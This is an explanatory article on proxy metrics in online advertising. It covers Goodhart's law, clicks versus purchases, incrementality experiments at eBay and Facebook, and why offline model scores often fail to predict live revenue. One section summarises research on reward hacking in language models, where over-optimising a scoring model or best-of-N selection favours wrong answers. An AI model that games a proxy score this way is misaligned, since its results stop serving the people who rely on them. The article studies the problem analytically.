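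Independent errors can therefore cancel the benefit of choosing, but in the limit they don't make the choice worse than random. For that, the errors have to be larger for the less valuable items, as they are in the two-ad example. Rearranging the formula for revenue gives

log CTR = log revenue − log value per click

so if log CTR is the proxy and log revenue is the goal, the error is minus the log of value per click. That error is higher for A, which earns less. Nobody has mismeasured anything, and more data about clicks would not help.

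### Goodhart's law and its variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, all of which occur in advertising.

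Choosing the options with the highest proxy scores also favours those whose scores are too high by error, which is called regressional Goodhart. For example, a new ad with 3 clicks in its first 100 impressions may score well only by luck. Every inexact proxy has this problem, though better measurement reduces it.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary values fails for extreme ones. Among ordinary ads, a higher CTR may well mean that more people are interested, but the very highest CTRs may come from accidental clicks, for example when the close button is too small. In the Chinese data, the campaign with by far the highest CTR was for installing a mobile app, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of its clicks were "fat finger" accidents. *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!* (2018) proposes identifying accidental clicks by how long people stay on the advertiser's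 page, because many advertisers don't share their conversion data.

The relationship between a proxy and its target can also fail at the extremes because the model fitted to it is too simple. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose users come to like whatever it shows them. The proxy was an estimate of user satisfaction that assumed tastes change slowly, when they actually changed quickly. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between estimated and true satisfaction was about 0.8. But the version with the highest estimate had a true score of only 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539.

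Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy without changing what made it a good indicator of the goal. Relevant ads get more clicks and more sales, so clickthrough rate (CTR) and sales are correlated. If a designer makes an ad's button bigger and brighter, clicks may rise, but the product is no more relevant than before. Choosing existing ads with high CTRs would at least have selected some relevant ones.

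Even improving ads' relevance can make CTR a worse guide to sales. Suppose a platform removes every ad that doesn't match the user's search. Clicks and sales per impression probably both go up. But the remaining ads are about equally relevant, so their CTRs now differ mostly because of things like headlines and colours. The platform would be wrong to expect the same gain in sales from raising CTR further.

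Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. If a platform gives cheaper placement to ads with high CTRs, advertisers have a reason to write headlines that tease people into clicking. Manheim and Garrabrant call the response to such an incentive a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them.

### When optimising a proxy is safe

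A proxy can be inaccurate and still safe to optimise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every item. It still ranks the items correctly, so the item with the highest score is the best one. CTR is likewise safe to optimise if every click is worth the same, because it then ranks ads in the same order as revenue does.

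Majka and El-Mhamdi show that a weaker condition is enough when value and error are jointly normal. If value varies more than error, a higher proxy means a higher expected value however value and error are correlated, because their covariance can't be negative enough to outweigh the variance of value. For the logarithms of CTR and revenue, the condition is that revenue per impression varies more between ads than value per click does. The two-ad example doesn't meet this condition, since the ads differ by a factor of two in revenue and a factor of four in value per click.

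Whether a proxy metric is safe to optimise also depends on how hard one optimises it. Most of the recent theory concerns language models, where a common method is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score from a scoring model. Choosing one ad from many candidates is similar, but the theoretical results assume that nobody reacts to the choice, whereas advertisers may respond by changing their bids.

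*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct and wrong answers whose scores both follow normal distributions. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, then generating more answers helps at first and later hurts, because the highest score of all increasingly belongs to a wrong answer. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

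n = exp( (difference in average score)² ÷ (2 × (difference in spread)²) )

where spread means standard deviation. If the averages differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.5, this happens at about 7 answers. If the spreads differ by 0.25, it takes about 3,000. Applied to ads, with good and bad ads in place of correct and wrong answers, the formula suggests that a scoring model could work well for choosing among a few ads and badly for choosing among thousands.

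True performance need not rise and then fall as a proxy is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes earlier work that found several patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising too hard must lower true performance, and gives a method for finding where to stop.

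*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a result it calls Goldilocks' law: a proxy that carries only a little information about the true goal can improve results if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough. A sufficiently capable optimiser does worse with the same proxy than if it had ignored it.

How much optimisation is safe depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a scoring model that learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that the gain in true quality over the original system is at most

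σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, p is the share of possible answers that suit a given request, and K measures how far the optimised system departs from the original. When a system picks the best of n candidates, K is a little less than log n.

The data limits the gain because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. The best of N draws from a normal distribution beats the average by only about σ√(2 log N), so the limit rises slowly as the data grows. If every answer suits every request, going from a million comparisons to a billion raises it by about a fifth. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of the data, so the number of candidates can grow roughly in proportion to the data. The system misses possible gains if K grows more slowly than this, and risks optimising the proxy's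 errors if it grows faster.

In tests of the formula, a large language model stood in for human judgement, and smaller models learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula fitted the results closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%.

Limiting K keeps the new system close to the old one. This makes sense because people check a proxy on data from the system they already have. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as good if it correlates with the true goal under an existing system, and optimisation as having gone wrong if the true result falls below what that system achieved. On an ad platform, CTR might track revenue well among ads the old model often showed, but much less well among ads it almost never showed.

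But staying close to the old system doesn't help if the errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that a system can then reach an arbitrarily high average score while behaving almost exactly as before. Suppose ads have an average score of $10 per thousand impressions, and a new model reassigns only one impression in a thousand, to an ad with a mistaken score of $10,000. The average score roughly doubles, but real revenue hardly changes. Capping scores prevents this. When Kwa and colleagues examined two scoring models for language models, the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring the tails of metrics in real applications as future work.

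## Whether people who click go on to buy, and whether the ad caused the purchase

How well clicks stand in for sales depends on whether the people who click on ads are also the people who buy. Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues tested this in a 2012 working paper, *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, using 58 display (banner) ad campaigns that the advertising firm m6d ran for well-known brands in 2011.

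### Clickers and buyers

m6d normally chose who saw each ad, so its ordinary records covered only people whom an earlier model had picked. For the study, the firm also showed each campaign's ads to about 5,000 randomly chosen people a day, for one to five months. (Strictly speaking, it tracked web browsers by their cookies, so someone with two devices could count twice.) As far as m6d knew, none of them had dealt with the brand before. The researchers recorded who clicked, who visited certain pages of the brand's website, and who bought something within seven days, with or without clicking.

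For each campaign, the researchers trained three simple statistical models of the same kind, one to predict clicks, one to predict site visits and one to predict purchases. All three used the same inputs, such as the age of the cookie, the type of browser and visits to 100 popular websites. The researchers then tested how well each model ranked people by their chance of buying. The fifth of people that a useful model ranks highest should include more than a fifth of the buyers.

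| Model trained on | Buyers in the top-ranked fifth, compared with chance | Average share of all buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.91 times | 18% |
| Site visits | 1.61 times | 32% |
| Purchases | 1.21 times | 24% |

Picking people at random would have found 20% of the buyers, slightly more than the click model did. On AUC, where guessing scores 0.5, the click models had a mean of 0.49 and a median of 0.51, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Some click models scored well on individual campaigns, but about as many scored worse than chance. Scores were also closer to 0.5 in campaigns with more purchases to test them on. We would expect both patterns if the good scores were luck.

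The purchase models averaged only 0.53, or 0.55 in campaigns with at least ten purchases. The site-visit models did significantly better than that. It may seem odd that a model trained on visitors finds more buyers than one trained on buyers, but almost half the campaigns had less than one purchase per million impressions, and a model trained on six purchases mostly learns the peculiarities of six people. Statisticians split a model's expected error into two parts:

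expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, and variance is the error that comes from having too little. Training on purchases gives low bias and high variance, while training on site visits gives high bias and low variance. As a simplified example, suppose a campaign has 1,000 site visits, the variance is 1 divided by the number of visits or purchases the model learns from, and learning from visits adds a squared bias of 0.02. The site-visit model's error is then 0.021. The purchase model's error is 0.1 with 10 purchases, 0.02 with 50 and 0.002 with 500, so purchases become the better training data at around 50.

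The real results roughly fit this. Site-visit models did better than purchase models mainly where purchases were scarce, and in the four campaigns with hundreds of purchases neither was clearly ahead. The click models also had more data than the purchase models, since clicks were at least ten times as common as purchases, but the people who clicked were the wrong people to learn from. Site visits also have a built-in advantage over clicks, because nobody can buy from a brand's website without visiting it, but many people buy without clicking on an ad.

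In 42 of the 58 campaigns, nobody who clicked bought anything. With clicks and purchases this rare, that could be chance, but Dalessandro and colleagues suggest several reasons why clickers might not resemble buyers. They cite a 2008 industry presentation, *Natural Born Clickers*, which found that a small group of people makes many of the clicks. According to an old trade article, MarTech's *Display Campaign Success*, only 16% of people click on any display ad in a given month, so the behaviour of the other 84% gives a click model no information except that they don't click. Some clicks are also fraudulent. And after the industry had judged ads by CTR for years, many ads were good at attracting clicks from people with no interest in the product.

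The study has limits. All four researchers worked for m6d, which sells ad targeting and benefits if advertisers stop judging it by clicks. One of them also held a post at New York University. The campaigns had unusually high purchase rates for display advertising, and none advertised products that people buy only offline, such as cars.

The data are also 15 years old, and the models were crude even for their time. A modern platform's click model uses far more information, so it may do better than guessing. Yahoo's later experiment with interchangeable images and headlines, described in the previous section, found clicks and conversions fairly well aligned, though Yahoo was choosing which version of an ad to show rather than which people to show it to. Clicks still differ greatly in value. In Kaiser and Schulze's 2026 data, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought shops about a third as much revenue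 as one from a Google search ad.

Advertisers still use site visits as a stand-in for purchases. In its help page *Set up Conversion Lift based on users*, Google recommends that they track actions that come before a purchase as a secondary measure when there are too few purchases to rely on.

Clicks are a better proxy for purchases with search ads. MarTech argues that clicks and conversions go closely together there because someone who searches for a product has already expressed an intention. According to the course notes *Advertising Measurement*, typically 0.1% to 0.5% of people convert after an ad, while search ads may convert 1% to 10% or more. But the notes add that it is even less clear with search ads whether people would have bought anyway.

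### Conversions that would have happened anyway

Attribution is the practice of crediting conversions, such as purchases, to ads. A common rule credits the last ad the customer clicked within a set number of days before the conversion, but that ad may not have caused it. A conversion that would not have happened without the ad is called incremental.

Suppose a shop can spend $300 to show an ad either to 1,000 people who left something in their online basket yesterday or to 1,000 people who have never visited. The shop credits the ad with every purchase by someone who saw it.

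| | Left a full basket | Never visited |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases with the ad | 105 | 30 |
| Purchases without the ad | 100 | 10 |
| Incremental purchases | 5 | 20 |
| Lift (incremental purchases ÷ purchases without the ad) | 5% | 200% |
| Cost per attributed purchase | $2.86 | $10 |
| Cost per incremental purchase | $60 | $15 |

A model that maximises conversions picks the people with full baskets, even if all its predictions are correct. So conversions are a proxy too, and the error consists of purchases that would have happened anyway:

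attributed conversions = incremental conversions + conversions that would have happened anyway

An ideal system would rank people by the difference that the ad makes:

chance of buying with the ad − chance of buying without it

Nobody can observe both what a person does after seeing an ad and what the same person would have done without seeing it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining incrementality*, traces every complication in the field to this. The usual solution is to compare a large group of people who saw the ad with a large group who didn't. Dalessandro and colleagues point out that clicks can't be compared this way, because a person who never saw the ad can't have clicked on it. A company can, however, count site visits and purchases in both groups.

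The number of attributed conversions also depends on how a platform counts them. Rijo (2026), in *Meta Pixel will count more conversions from Nov 12*, reported that Meta's tracking tool would start matching purchases to ads on the shopper's own device, unless the advertiser opted out. The reported cost per conversion then falls even if sales don't increase. As of late October, Meta had not said whether its bidding software would use the additional conversions.

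### Search ads at eBay

eBay had been paying for ads that appeared when people searched for its own name. In March 2012 it stopped buying them on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, and Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, found that 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the unpaid links. People who type "eBay" into a search engine are on their way to eBay, and they had been clicking on the ad because it was at the top of the page. The ads would have looked excellent by CTR or by conversion rate, but they had no measurable short-term benefit.

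eBay switched off its ads in a random selection of US media markets for searches that didn't mention its name, and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. The ads brought in new and occasional customers, but eBay spent most of the money on clicks by regular customers, who bought about as much without the ads. The average return was −63%, so a dollar of advertising brought back about 37 cents. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −124% to −3%, but conventional analysis of eBay's data had suggested large profits. That analysis was wrong because people search and click more when they already intend to buy. Search clicks can therefore be closely linked to purchases, and look like a good proxy for them, because of the customers whom the ads influence least.

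eBay was already famous, and a lesser-known shop may have to advertise on its own name to stop competitors from taking the top of the page. The experiments also measured short-term sales only.

### Fifteen campaigns on Facebook

eBay could experiment by switching its ads off. Most advertisers instead try to work out the effect from records of who saw the ads and who bought. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, checked how well this works, using 15 US campaigns that Facebook had run as randomised experiments in 2015. Facebook assigned people at random to a test group, which could see the campaign's ads, or a control group, which couldn't. Whenever a member of the control group would have seen one, Facebook showed the runner-up in the auction instead.

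One campaign, for a retailer, covered 25.5 million people over two weeks. In the test group 0.045% bought something online, against 0.033% in the control group. (The researchers rescaled the rates to keep the real ones secret, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The difference is 0.012 percentage points, but only 37% of the test group actually saw an ad, so the effect on those who did was

0.012 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.033 percentage points

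People who saw an ad bought at a rate of 0.079%. Without the ad, the rate would have been 0.046%. The difference of 0.033 percentage points is a lift of about 73% (the exact figure depends on unrounded rates), with a 95% interval from 49% to 103%.

The researchers then ignored the control group and tried to recover this number from the test group alone, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to. Comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't gave a lift of 316%. Comparing only people of the same age and gender reduced it to 222%. When the researchers used all their data, including Facebook activity and census data, one method gave 74%, almost exactly the experiment's result.

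It worked less well in another campaign, where the true lift was 2.4% and the closest estimate was 1,306%. Only 6.6% of the test group had seen that ad, and Gordon and colleagues suspect that Facebook had shown it to the people most likely to respond. In a third campaign, also with a true lift of 2.4%, most methods gave negative estimates, which would mean that the ads had reduced purchases. For 7 of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently off by more than a factor of three. No method was reliably the best, so an advertiser couldn't have known which one to trust.

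These errors arise because people who see an ad differ from people who don't. They spend more time online and shop more there. The platform also aims ads at people it expects to buy, and rival advertisers' bids affect who sees the ad. The better the platform gets at finding likely buyers, the more an ad gets credit for purchases it didn't cause.

### 663 more experiments

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether better data and newer methods could solve the problem. They used 663 Facebook experiments from November 2019 to March 2020, with more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own predictions of who would convert. One method matched people who saw the ad with people who had been equally likely to see it but didn't. The other, double machine learning, combined a model of who sees the ad with a model of who buys. The table gives the median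 lifts.

| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate steps, such as adding to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchase and similar final steps | 5% | 24% | 64% |

A lift of 5% means that of every 105 purchases by people who saw the ad, 100 would have happened anyway. The median effect was about 2 extra conversions per 10,000 people who saw an ad. That can still be profitable if the ads are cheap enough, but an advertiser who relied on the matching estimate would expect almost 13 times as many extra sales as the ads produced.

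Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. For each ad slot, an auction decides whether a person sees the ad, based on what the platform knows at that moment. An analyst would need records of those auctions to correct for this, and storing billions of them a day would be very expensive. The estimates were less inaccurate for campaigns aimed at new customers than for ads that follow people who have already shown interest, probably because new customers rarely buy without seeing an ad.

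The table also shows a problem with using site visits as a proxy, since the median lift was about six times as high for page views as for purchases. The 2018 paper mentions a smaller gap in Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer's 432 tests of Google display ads, where the median lift was 16% for site visits and 8% for purchases. (Different campaigns measured different outcomes, so neither ratio is exact.) Ads can easily send people to a page they would never have found, but people who already know a shop can buy from it without seeing an ad. Site visits may identify who is likely to buy, as m6d found, but an advertiser who assumes that 29% more visits mean 29% more sales will greatly overestimate the ad's effect on sales.

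Gordon and colleagues disclose in the published version that Gordon and Zettelmeyer worked for Facebook three hours a week to get access to the data, and that Moakler works for Meta and owns its stock. Their conclusion that advertisers need randomised experiments suits Meta, which offers them. But it also means that many ads on Facebook do less than advertisers believe, which is against Meta's interests. The sample covers only advertisers who chose to experiment, and others may get different results.

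### What platforms offered in 2025 and 2026

Meta and Google both let advertisers run randomised tests under the name Conversion Lift. But the advertiser has to withhold ads from some potential customers, and the test has to be very large. The median experiment in *Close Enough?* covered about 7.3 million people. Even so, about a quarter of the measurements had less than a 50% chance of detecting a lift of 10%, which is twice the median lift for purchases.

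PPC Land reports that Meta has encouraged testing by citing a 2020 Harvard Business Review study in which businesses that ran 15 or more experiments a year had 30% higher ad performance than those that ran none. Google recommends trying its "data-driven" attribution, and says on its help page that campaigns using it are associated with higher lift. Neither comparison shows that the advice works. Businesses that run many experiments may simply be better at advertising, just as people who see an ad may already be more likely to buy.

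In October 2026 Meta reported that, in its own tests in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, campaigns with 30% partnership ads, which advertisers run together with online creators, cut the cost of an incremental purchase by 45%. Incremental purchases are the right thing to measure, but Meta sells the ads, and *Meta says partnership ads cut incremental purchase costs 45% in EMEA tests* (Rijo, 2026) questions whether tests at 92% confidence are conclusive. At that level, a test of two equally good campaigns would find a difference 8% of the time, rather than the customary 5%. Meta also cited figures from the IPA, a British advertising trade body, that put creators' ads at 151 on an index of long-term return and 99 on short-term return. The average is presumably 100, in which case a test lasting a few weeks would miss most of what makes these ads worthwhile.

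In 2025 Meta introduced a setting called incremental attribution, which lets advertisers aim for incremental conversions without a new control group. A model that Meta trained on thousands of past campaigns estimates which conversions the ads caused, AdExchanger reports. This is much cheaper than a lift test, but the advertiser has to trust the model's estimates.

The ad agency Seer Interactive looked at what the model reported for a handful of its accounts, which had spent $1.05 million in April 2025. On average it classed 87% of their conversions as incremental. If that were true of all purchases by people who saw the ads, the lift would be

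0.87 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 670%

compared with a median of 5% in the Facebook experiments. The two figures don't contradict each other outright. Meta's 87% covers only conversions that it attributes to ads, while the experiments counted all purchases by people who saw them, and many of those people may have barely noticed the ad. Still, 87% is a model's estimate rather than the result of an experiment, and Meta benefits if it is high. Rijo (2026), in *Facebook's own tests show standard ad measurement often off by 3x*, uses the 663 experiments to question modelled lift figures of this kind.

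The general idea of learning from past experiments has better evidence. Nordqvist (2026), in *Ad experiments can help predict which campaigns drive additional sales*, describes a working paper in which Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer analysed 2,226 experiments on Meta's platforms. They found that the results of some experiments help to predict how many incremental conversions other campaigns produce. The methods that failed in *Close Enough?* were attempts to make the people who saw an ad comparable with those who didn't, one campaign at a time. The new method uses campaigns whose true effects are known to predict the effects of others.

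This doesn't show that Meta's setting works, since the product may use a different method or be less accurate. Predictions based on past campaigns may also be wrong for new kinds of ads. If advertisers stopped running lift tests because the predictions seemed good enough, Meta would have no new results to check the predictions against.

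## Why a model that scores well in testing can earn nothing when launched

Before engineers use a new model in a live auction, they test it on logged impressions that they left out of its training. They already know which of those impressions led to clicks, so they can score the predictions quickly and without risking revenue. They usually drop a model that scores badly, but a good score is weaker evidence of success than it seems. Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi (2018), in *Learning to Match*, discuss hundreds of models at the travel site Booking.com and write that new ones often beat a successful old model offline but have no effect on the business.

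### What AUC and log loss measure

AUC depends only on the order of a model's predictions. If every clicked impression is paired with every unclicked one, AUC is the share of pairs in which the clicked impression has the higher prediction, with ties counting as half.

Log loss scores the predictions themselves. If a model predicts a click with probability p, the penalty for that impression is

−log(p) if the person clicked, −log(1 − p) if not

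and log loss is the average penalty. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 2% costs 3.91 if there was a click and 0.02 if there wasn't. For an ad with a true clickthrough rate (CTR) of 2%, the average penalty is lowest when the model predicts exactly 2%. So log loss rewards calibration, which AUC ignores.

Neither metric accounts for bids. Suppose ad X has a true CTR of 2% and a bid of $1, and ad Y has a true CTR of 1% and a bid of $3. If advertisers pay what they bid, Y earns $30 per thousand impressions and X earns $20, so Y should get the slot. The table compares four models on test data with the same number of impressions for each ad.

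| Model | Prediction for X | Prediction for Y | AUC | Log loss | Ad chosen | Revenue per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2% | 1% | 0.585 | 0.0770 | Y | $30 |
| Halves Y only | 2% | 0.5% | 0.585 | 0.0780 | X | $20 |
| Same for every ad | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.0779 | Y | $30 |
| Halves both | 1% | 0.5% | 0.585 | 0.0799 | Y | $30 |

The second model still predicts a higher CTR for X than for Y, so its AUC is as good as the exact model's. But Y's ranking score drops from $30 to $15, so X wins with $20 and the platform loses a third of its revenue from the slot. The second model's log loss is only 1.3% worse than the exact model's. It is also better than that of the model that halves both predictions, even though that model picks the right ad. The model that predicts 1.5% for every ad has an AUC no better than chance, but Y still wins because it has the higher bid.

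This choice depends only on the ratio of the two predicted CTRs. X's bid is a third of Y's, so Y wins as long as its predicted CTR is more than a third of X's. Y's true CTR is half of X's, but the second model predicts a quarter, so X wins. An engineer could catch this error by checking calibration for each ad, or at least for each kind of ad. Checking the average over all ads is not enough, because overestimates for some ads can cancel out underestimates for others.

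Yi, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Predictive Model Performance*, describe other problems with AUC that they met while working on Microsoft's search engine Bing. One is that AUC depends on how many impressions in the test data are of ads that almost nobody clicks. In one of their examples, a perfectly calibrated model has an AUC of 0.919. They then add about nine million impressions of such ads and make the model overestimate their CTR tenfold. AUC rises to 0.954, because the clicked impressions now outrank millions of the added ones.

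In another example, AUC falls from 0.980 to 0.907 because a model mixes up two groups of ads with very low predictions. The predictions for the ads most likely to win stay the same, so users would see roughly the same ads as before. A team that compares models by AUC could therefore spend months improving predictions for ads that will never win an auction. (It could also reject a good model for doing badly on them.)

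Comparing AUC between datasets can also mislead. A model for ads on partner websites had an AUC about 3% higher than one for search ads, but its predictions averaged 14% below the actual CTR, while the search model's were only 2% too high. Even so, Yi and colleagues found AUC more reliable than the other standard offline metrics, especially when they measured it only on the ads above the search results.

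### A click model that lost clicks

One new click model at Bing improved AUC by 8.6% and relative information gain by 19.5%. Relative information gain is log loss rescaled to show how much better a model does than always predicting the average CTR. When Yi and colleagues tried the model on live traffic, ad clicks per search page fell by 10%.

The new model overestimated click probabilities, most of all for ads that people rarely click. This can cause a poor ad to replace a better one, which reduces clicks, whereas overestimating a popular ad does little harm because it would probably have been shown anyway. AUC and relative information gain average over the whole range of predictions, so improvements elsewhere in that range hid the error.

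To address this problem, Yi and colleagues reran old auctions with the new model's predictions and estimated how many clicks the new winners would have got. If the logs contained the same ad for the same search in the same position, they used its recorded CTR. If the ad had appeared in a different position, they adjusted its CTR for the usual difference between the two positions. If the ad had never appeared for that search, they used the average CTR for the position.

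They tested this on another model. The standard metrics gave no useful guidance for it, as AUC rose by 0.2% and relative information gain by 78%. The simulation predicted 40% more clicks per search page, and the live test found 39% more. For ads above the search results, the simulation predicted 46% more clicks and the live test found 44% more.

This is impressive because Yi and colleagues had first searched for the settings with the best simulated result, which ought to have made the simulation too optimistic. But it is a single comparison of clicks. Some of the gain may have come from the settings, which could include how much weight the auction gives to CTR relative to bids. Lahaie and Pennock's simulations of Yahoo auctions suggested that giving CTR more weight can bring more clicks but less revenue.

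A simulation can also estimate revenue by multiplying the estimated clicks by the prices from the rerun auctions. But it uses logged bids that advertisers made under the old model, so it would miss any later changes in bidding.

### What the logs leave out

The simulation is weakest for ads that the old model never showed, because it can only treat them as average. Every test on logged data has this weakness. A new model that differs a lot from the old one will often choose ads for people who were never shown them, so the log has no record of whether those people would have clicked.

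Suppose sports fans click on an ad 3% of the time and other people 1% of the time, and the two groups are the same size. The old model showed the ad to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others, so the CTR in the logs is 2.8%. If a new model shows the ad to everyone, the CTR will be 2%.

Engineers can correct for this by dividing each logged impression by the probability that the old model would show the ad to that person, a method called inverse propensity weighting. Each impression to a fan then counts as 1.11 impressions, each impression to someone else counts as 10, and the estimate is 2%. Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because a few clicks from people with large weights can change it substantially. It cannot help if the old model never showed the ad to non-fans. Mavridis and colleagues add that the method needs an extra model to estimate the probabilities, and that its guarantees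 depend on very strong assumptions.

The data can also leave out people whose outcomes never become known. Booking.com uses a model to predict, while customers are still shopping, whether they will make a special request. But customers can only make special requests when they book, so nobody knows whether the predictions were right for people who left without booking. A good score among bookers may be a poor guide to how well the model works for shoppers in general.

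Mavridis and colleagues suggest testing for this problem by training another model to tell the cases with known outcomes from the rest. If the model can do this easily, the two groups differ a lot, and the offline score is probably misleading.

A platform can fill the gaps in its data by showing some ads at random, as the advertising firm m6d did in the study of clickers and buyers. It earns less on those impressions, but it learns about ads and people that its model would not have selected.

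Academic researchers usually have only logged data, and often less of it than companies do. In *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems*, Jannach and Jugovac (2019) point out that public datasets often contain no prices or profits. Researchers using such data can show that a recommender predicts people's choices more accurately, but they can't check whether it would earn more.

### Different inputs in live use

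A model may also make worse predictions after launch than it did in the test, because its inputs are different. Suppose one input is the number of products a person has viewed today. If the training data contains the total for the whole day, the model learns to rely on views from after the ad appeared. The live system has only the views so far, or perhaps yesterday's total if the count updates overnight.

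Embeddings can cause a less obvious mismatch. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a person or an ad, and many systems predict a person's interest in an ad by multiplying their two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. To save time, the platform calculates the ads' embeddings in advance.

Say a person and an ad that suit each other both have the embedding (1, 0), which gives a score of 1. After retraining, both might have the embedding (0, 1), and the score is still 1. But if the platform updates the people's embeddings first, it combines the person's new (0, 1) with the ad's old (1, 0), and the score is 0. The offline test would not reveal this if it used embeddings from the same version of the model for both.

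Song, Miao and Kumar (2024) report in *How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models* that several successive versions of the delivery company DoorDash's ads ranking model showed a gap between offline and live performance. They call such gaps a common and persistent problem in the industry.

Checking live predictions against outcomes takes time when the outcome is a purchase, and even longer when it is a hotel guest's review. Booking.com therefore looks at a histogram of the predictions, which doesn't require outcomes. According to Mavridis and colleagues, a model that separates two groups well should produce two smooth peaks, whereas one extreme spike might mean that an input has the wrong scale. The histogram can reveal a fault early, but it can't show that a model is good, and it doesn't work for models that only rank items.

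A larger model that takes longer to respond can also lose more sales through the delay than it gains through better predictions, and an offline test doesn't measure the delay. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) describes an experiment in which Booking.com deliberately slowed its service. Increasing response time by about 30% reduced the conversion rate by about 0.5%.

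In 2026, Pinterest's engineers reported that a new conversion model brought no gain in live use, even though it had lower log loss than the old one everywhere they compared the two. Log loss penalises poor calibration, so the new model can't simply have ranked ads better while predicting worse probabilities, as can happen when AUC improves. Worse predictions for one group of ads are also an unlikely explanation, because log loss was lower in every comparison. A mismatch between test and live inputs could explain the result, as could other stages of the system discarding the gain.

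### Gains that other stages discard

An ad platform narrows down its candidates in several stages, so an improvement at one stage has to survive the others. Suppose a new retrieval model finds a better ad in 10% of requests. If the pre-ranking model keeps that ad half the time, and the ad then wins a fifth of its auctions, the new model changes only

10% × 50% × 20% = 1%

of impressions. If each of those impressions earns 20% more, total revenue rises by 0.2%, which would be difficult to detect in a live test. The retrieval model's offline score might have improved a great deal.

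The later models can reject good ads as well as bad ones. They learned mostly from ads that the old retrieval model found, so they may underestimate new kinds of ads. A better ranking model is limited by the earlier stages, since it can't choose an ad they have already removed.

Offline scores should therefore predict revenue better at stages closer to the auction. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) finds some support for this. It compares models' offline scores with their revenue in live tests, and the correlation is generally higher for pre-ranking than for the retrieval stage before it. The paper's explanation is that retrieval uses several methods to search for ads in parallel, and improving one that supplies only a few of the candidates hardly affects revenue. The correlation stays strong only if the most influential method remains dominant.

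### When the old model is already good

A new model can only earn more where it makes a different choice from the old one. For yes-or-no predictions, the share of cases in which two models disagree is at most

(1 − accuracy of the old model) + (1 − accuracy of the new model)

Mavridis and colleagues give the example of an old model with 80% accuracy and a new one with 90%. The two can disagree in at most 30% of cases, and only if the new model corrects all the old model's mistakes and makes all its own where the old model was right. They call this extremely optimistic. With accuracies of 95% and 97%, the limit is 8%.

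Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of Japanese slides about Booking.com's work, describes a more realistic case. The old model is wrong in 20% of cases. The new model corrects half of those mistakes but makes new ones in 5% of cases. The two models therefore disagree in about 15% of cases, and the new model is better in two thirds of those and worse in the rest.

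The outputs of ranking models differ more often than those of yes-or-no classifiers, because there are many more ways to order a list than to choose between yes and no. But the top of the list tends to vary less between models than the rest, and only the top matters when there is one ad slot.

Even a large gain in accuracy can be worth little when a fairly good model is enough. Booking.com uses a model to guess which customers are travelling with children, to remind them to enter how many. Many families forget, and find out late in their search that the place they want has no room for the children. Once the model identifies most families, reminding the rest adds little. Mavridis and colleagues found that with such models, only big improvements in accuracy had a visible commercial effect.

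### Booking.com's 23 comparisons

Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez looked at how often better offline scores had led to better business results. They collected 23 randomised live experiments, each comparing a successful model with a candidate to replace it. For each pair, they calculated the relative change in the offline score and in a business metric such as the conversion rate. The offline score was AUC for classification models and mean reciprocal rank, a ranking metric, for ranking models.

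The correlation between offline gains and business gains was −0.1, with a 90% interval from −0.45 to 0.27, so the data show no sign that larger offline gains led to larger business gains. Even a correlation of 0.27, the top of the interval, would mean that offline gains accounted for only about 7% of the variation in business gains.

This result rules out, at least at Booking.com, using the size of an offline gain to forecast the size of a business gain, and the paper describes offline performance as "just a health check". It doesn't show that a model with a terrible AUC would do as well as one with a good AUC, because all the candidates were competing with models that had already proved their worth. The comparison also pools models with different jobs, and a 1% gain in AUC may be worth far more in one job than in another. Noise in the live results would also pull the correlation towards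 zero.

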